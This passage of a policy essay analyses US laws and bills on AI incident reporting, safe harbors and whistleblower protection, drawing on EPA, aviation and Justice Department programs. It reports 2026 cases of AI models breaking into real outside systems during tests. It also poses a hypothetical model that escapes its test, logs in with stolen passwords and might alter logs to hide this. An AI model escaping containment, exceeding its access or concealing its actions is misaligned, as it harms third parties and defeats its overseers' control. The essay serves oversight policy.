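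AI companies may also worry that competition authorities will accuse them of colluding if they exchange information about dangers. SA 6561, an amendment to the annual defense bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt companies from antitrust law if they shared information or assistance in good faith and only to reduce AI security risks (Congressional Record, 2026). They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Attorney General in writing.

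In court, the companies would have to prove that they met these conditions. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, and the government could use the companies' notices only to police abuse of the exemption. Under SA 6561, OpenAI could tell Google how its agents had escaped from a test, which might help Google prevent a similar escape. But the amendment would not protect OpenAI from a safety regulator or a victim's lawsuit. The Senate ordered SA 6561 to lie on the table on 13 July 2026, as it had done with Grassley's amendment.

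### The 2026 break-ins as a test

Several developers disclosed serious incidents in 2026 without any safe harbor. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported.

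The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September. The investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not been public before, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In October the agency demanded documents from both companies over recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary of Curi's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

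The public evidence does not show that the companies' disclosures prompted the FTC's investigation. The FTC could have acted because of the incidents themselves, and it could have learned about some of them from other sources. For example, Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

A use restriction like CIRCIA's would probably not have prevented the FTC's demands. It would have kept a confidential report out of an enforcement case, but the agency could still have asked for test logs, internal messages and marketing materials that weren't created for the report, and relied on anything the companies had published. A reduced penalty might have helped the companies more, but only if the FTC found a violation.

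The disclosures show that some developers will report serious incidents without legal protection, but they can't show how many others developers have kept quiet about. They also come from a year of intense public attention, when a company might have expected a hidden break-in to become public anyway.

SB 53 might not have required any of these reports. A model breaking into another company's computers would count as a reportable loss of control only if somebody was injured, and Anthropic said it found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The FRONTIER Act would be more likely to cover these incidents.

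### Whether reporting needs a reward

The main argument for safe harbor is that fear of lawsuits affects what a company writes down, long before it decides whether to report. After an incident, engineers need to record what happened, who knew about the weakness and what would have prevented it, and a victim's lawyer would want that same record as evidence.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers about data breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach so that its findings stay confidential in court. Some tell investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, so the company may learn less from its own breach. AI developers have similar incentives, and they often need a detailed investigation to work out why a model behaved as it did.

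However, a use restriction like CIRCIA's would only partly solve this. It protects documents created solely for the report, but not an engineer's analysis written to fix the problem. Protecting that analysis too would encourage candor, but it would deprive victims of evidence they may have no other way to get.

The main reason for caution is that safe harbor could make it harder for victims to recover their losses. If the developer had immunity, the hospital would have to pay for the developer's mistake. A restriction on how the report can be used would let the hospital sue, but could make its case harder to prove because the developer holds most of the records of what the agent did and why. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only the report and requiring developers to preserve their logs and give them to victims.

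Another objection is that a company shouldn't need a reward for doing what the law already requires. Whether the threat of a fine is enough to make a company report depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer would pay $20 million in claims if it reported an incident, and would have a one-in-five chance of being caught if it hid the incident. If caught, it would pay the claims and a fine.

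With a single $1 million fine, as under SB 53, hiding the incident costs an average of $4.2 million (one-fifth of $21 million), far less than reporting it. If the fine is $1 million a day and the incident is discovered after 100 days, as could happen under the FRONTIER Act, hiding it costs an average of $24 million (one-fifth of $120 million), so reporting is cheaper even without safe harbor. But these are maximum fines, and a court might impose much less.

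The objection also doesn't apply to incidents that the law does not require companies to report, which is where safe harbor could add the most information. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has no duty to disclose a near miss. If it reports one voluntarily, the public-records exemption may not cover the report, because the exemption applies to reports of critical safety incidents.

### What one self-disclosure program achieved

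Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that disclose their own violations. To get a lower penalty under its Audit Policy, a company must find the violation voluntarily, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60 days. Violations found through monitoring that the law requires don't qualify, nor do repeat violations or those that cause serious actual harm.

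A company that meets all nine conditions of the EPA's policy avoids the entire punitive part of the fine. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, that part falls by 75%. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

The EPA reported that by October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that most of these violations were relatively minor. They were more likely to involve missing paperwork, and less likely to involve pollution, than violations the EPA found itself.

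In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. They later found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Some of these companies may have been more conscientious to begin with.

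This evidence suggests that lighter penalties can lead companies to report more, but work best when companies also expect regulators to find violations. A similar program for AI would probably attract reports of mostly minor incidents. These could be more useful than a factory's reports of missing paperwork, because an AI agent that escapes from a test without hurting anyone may reveal a weakness that other developers share. Lawmakers could follow the EPA's design by reducing penalties for developers that voluntarily report near misses, while keeping full penalties for serious harm and for failing to make a mandatory report.

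## Protecting individuals, companies or both

Regulators can miss an AI incident because a company hides it or because the company avoids learning about it. Anti-retaliation protection is the better remedy when a company hides incidents, while safe harbor is better suited to companies that are afraid to investigate or keep records.

### Hiding an incident and avoiding the facts

Suppose a security team writes a full account of how a model escaped from a test, and executives decide to tell nobody. If the law protects the team, any member can take the account to a regulator. A safe harbor for the company helps less in this case, because executives who expect the escape to stay secret see no penalty to avoid.

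Now suppose the executives suspect an escape but tell the team not to examine the logs. The team has no finding to disclose, and the company can truthfully tell a regulator that it knows of no incident. A use restriction could make the executives more willing to look, since a candid report would not become evidence against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, adds that a reporting duty can be less useful when companies keep less thorough records for fear of lawsuits.

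Employees can help with this failure too, by reporting orders not to investigate. But managers who worry about disclosures may let fewer people see the evidence, so the company would understand its own incidents less well.

The wording of a reporting duty also affects how much a company gains by not investigating. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report after "discovering" an incident, so a company that never finishes its investigation can argue that the 15 days never began. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would start once the developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so a developer with suspicious logs could not wait for proof.

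### Three positions

Few authors argue directly about whether the law should protect employees, companies or both. Wei and Heim compare many ways to design a reporting system but explicitly leave out whistleblowing. The arguments for each position come mainly from work on narrower questions.

The Right to Warn signatories asked for protection only for individuals, arguing that a company may stay silent when that benefits it. OpenAI's late disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. However, an employee often sees only part of an incident. An engineer who notices a model logging in to an outside server may not know that the server's owner had agreed to the test.

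A partial report can be enough to start an inquiry if the agency receiving it can get the rest of the facts. The Canary Institute, which comments on AI legislation, objects in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act gives the new AI security official no subpoena power to follow up on incident reports. Under that bill, an employee who brought copies of company logs would therefore help far more than one who brought only a suspicion.

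There is a good case for protecting companies, though hardly anyone argues for protecting them instead of employees. The developer has the complete logs and can repair the fault the same day. Wei and Heim report that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. This is weak evidence about AI companies because the survey covered individual doctors and recorded only what they said they would do.

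But the threat of enforcement can also make companies safer. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. A broad safe harbor could weaken that deterrent.

Supporters could answer by limiting the safe harbor to near misses, which leave no victims to compensate. Near misses also make up most incidents in some fields. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. But a company could then escape punishment for recklessness because it had been lucky.

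The Canary Institute comes closest to arguing for protecting both. It wants Congress to add employee protections to the FRONTIER Act, and it praises aviation for offering immunity to people who promptly report near misses. The Great American AI Act draft, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, had already combined whistleblower protections with incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is shorter.

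Protecting both individuals and companies is appealing because each protection covers a failure that the other mostly misses. The main objection is that the two protections may work against each other. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely help people learn from incidents and also hold companies accountable, because people are less candid with an agency that might fine them. They suggest separate systems, each with one goal. For AI, employees could report hidden incidents to an enforcement agency, while companies could report near misses to a body with no power to punish them.

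### How the protections affect each other

Even under separate systems, an employee and a company will often report the same incident, so what one does changes the other's legal position.

An employee's warning can start the company's deadline for reporting an incident. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, and a written warning to a manager makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't know. A company might respond by discouraging such warnings, which is one reason to protect reports to managers as strongly as reports to the government.

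A company also has a reason to report first if an employee might go to the authorities. According to LawAI, SB 53 has the further benefit of giving companies an incentive to tell staff what they have already reported, because employees may tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company has failed to report an incident.

The two protections conflict most when the company's protection is immunity. Suppose a developer reports an escape and receives immunity, and an engineer later shows that executives had ignored three months of warnings. The engineer keeps their job, but the government can no longer penalize the company for ignoring the warnings. Lawmakers could avoid this by withdrawing immunity from any company whose report was incomplete or misleading.

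A use restriction like CIRCIA's causes less trouble, because regulators could still act on the same facts if an engineer supplied them.

A company that has reported an incident might also argue that an employee who then contacts the agency has disclosed nothing new and is therefore not protected. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, in which a nightclub had fired a worker who complained to its owner about unpaid wages. The court held that the state's general whistleblower law protects a report of unlawful activity even if the employer or agency already knew about it. An AI employee in California could therefore correct a company's misleading report without losing that protection.

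Confidentiality can cause a similar problem, because a company that has filed a confidential report might tell employees that they can no longer discuss the incident with anyone. SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but the FRONTIER Act has no such rule. A law that keeps companies' reports confidential should state that this confidentiality does not stop employees from telling the authorities what they know.

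### Separate programs in aviation

US aviation protects individuals and airlines through different programs. Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes and other hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports in enforcement. Wei and Heim say that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and that people trust it partly because NASA does not regulate airlines.

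In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups of workers, including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

Aviation's reporting system mainly protects workers from the regulator, which can suspend a pilot's license. AI engineers have no such license and are more likely to fear their employer. In aviation, a separate statute bans airlines from retaliating against workers who report safety violations.

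Airlines can report their own violations through a separate program, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline can generally avoid a fine if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and puts a lasting fix in place. An airline and one of its mechanics can therefore each report the same faulty repair without the other's cooperation.

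The railroad industry tried to copy the reporting system for workers, with NASA again handling the reports. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective. Workers could use it only if their railroad had joined. An AI version would be better if it accepted reports from any employee, whether or not the developer had joined.

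Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary approach would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, and unions help run one of the main aviation programs. These objections apply more strongly to relying on companies' goodwill than to giving individual employees a safe place to report.

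### The Justice Department's 120-day rule

A US Department of Justice policy links the leniency a company receives to an employee's warning. A company that voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates with prosecutors and fixes the problem can usually avoid prosecution. Normally it must report before the department learns of the crime from someone else.

The Department of Justice made an exception for companies whose employees report both internally and to the government. In its original form, the rule let a company keep its chance of leniency if it reported within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal warning, even if the employee had reported to the department first.

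The rule became stricter in March 2026, when the department adopted its first enforcement policy covering all its corporate criminal cases. A company must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 120 days, even if it has not finished investigating, according to the National Law Review. Prosecutors can therefore reject a report made on day 100 if they think the company could reasonably have made it on day 30, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

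Suppose a bookkeeper tells the compliance office on 1 March that executives are bribing officials, and tells the Justice Department the next day. The company has until 29 June at the latest to report. The bookkeeper also has a financial incentive, because whistleblowers can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million the government recovers through forfeiture, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

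The exception gives companies a reason to run internal reporting channels that employees trust. If the bookkeeper had gone only to the government, the company would have had no 120-day window. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* notes that the policy applies only to companies, so the executives don't share in the leniency. A company's report of an AI incident should not protect managers who hid it either.

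Lawmakers would have to change two features of the rule for AI. A company gets credit only for reports that the law did not already require, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). An AI law that copied this feature could therefore reward a developer for disclosing a near miss that SB 53 does not cover, but not for a report that the FRONTIER Act would make mandatory. The 120-day deadline is also too long. It may suit a fraud that has already ended, but a model that is breaking into other companies' computers could do a great deal of harm in that time.

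### An engineer, an escaped model and inactive managers

Suppose a frontier developer in California with more than $500 million in annual revenue is testing a new model. An engineer finds that the model has left the test environment and used stolen passwords to log in to two other companies' servers. Nobody is hurt. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing.

None of the laws or bills below would require the engineer to report the incident to the government. They differ in what the company must do and in how well they protect an engineer who speaks up.

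| | What the company must do | What the engineer may do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not report, unless the model deceived its developer | Report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General | The engineer may have no protection if the danger is not catastrophic |
| Grassley's bill | Not retaliate | Report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress | A court may find the danger too speculative |
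| FRONTIER Act | Report within 72 hours if this is a "loss of control" | Use a confidential channel open to the public | The company faces daily fines; the engineer has no federal protection against dismissal |
| A design protecting both | Report within 72 hours | Report at any time, with protection | The company loses its safe harbor if it delays or retaliates |

Under SB 53, the company would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived its developer, because the escape hurt nobody and deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm. The legislature deliberately required harm for the other kinds. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

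Developers do not have to report deception if they were running a test designed to provoke it. The company might have to report the model's escape within 15 days if the model had altered the logs to hide it, but probably not if the model had simply found an open network connection.

The engineer's best option may be to report a breach of the company's own safety framework. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, and to follow what they publish. If the framework promises an investigation of every escape, the manager's inaction violates the law, and LawAI explains that any employee may report that violation. Without such a promise, the engineer would be protected only if they were a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe.

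Under Grassley's bill, the company would have no duty to report the escape, but the manager's inaction would help the engineer meet the bill's "failure to appropriately respond" test. The engineer's case would be stronger if the company planned to release the model next week, and weaker if it had already shut the model down.

Neither this bill nor SB 53 expressly protects an engineer who warns the two companies whose servers the model entered. Those companies may need the information most urgently, since they have to change their passwords and check for damage. It would be safer for the engineer to tell law enforcement and ask it to warn them.

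Under the FRONTIER Act, if the engineer's warning at 10 a.m. on Monday gave the company enough facts, its report would be due at 10 a.m. on Thursday. Reporting 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The bill doesn't define "loss of control." The Canary Institute reads the term as covering any escape from a test environment, and in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* it asks Congress to define the term so that companies can't dispute that reading. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, has also sought new language on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

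The engineer could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but might get no response. Under the U.S. House text, the AI security official must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists no employee protections in any of the bill's nine sections.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of federal law, so the Canary Institute is too pessimistic about California when it concludes that employees who used the channel could not keep their jobs. But the company would not violate the reporting rule until Thursday's deadline had passed, so an engineer who contacted the government on Tuesday might have less protection than one who waited until Friday, even though a safety law should encourage early reporting.

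Congress could protect both individuals and companies by keeping the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, adding the employee protections from Grassley's bill and borrowing the Justice Department's exception for companies whose employees report first. The engineer could then warn the manager on Monday and the government on Tuesday, and be protected both times.

If the company sent a complete report by Thursday, the government could not use that report to fine it for poor security, even though the engineer had reported first. The government could still suspend the model in an emergency and use the logs and the engineer's evidence. The two outside companies could still sue. If the manager did nothing until Friday, or the company fired the engineer, the company would lose the protection for its report and face the usual penalties.

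The restriction would help the company less here than if nobody else had come forward, because the engineer could give the government many of the same facts. But the company would also gain less by staying silent, since the government would probably hear about the escape anyway.
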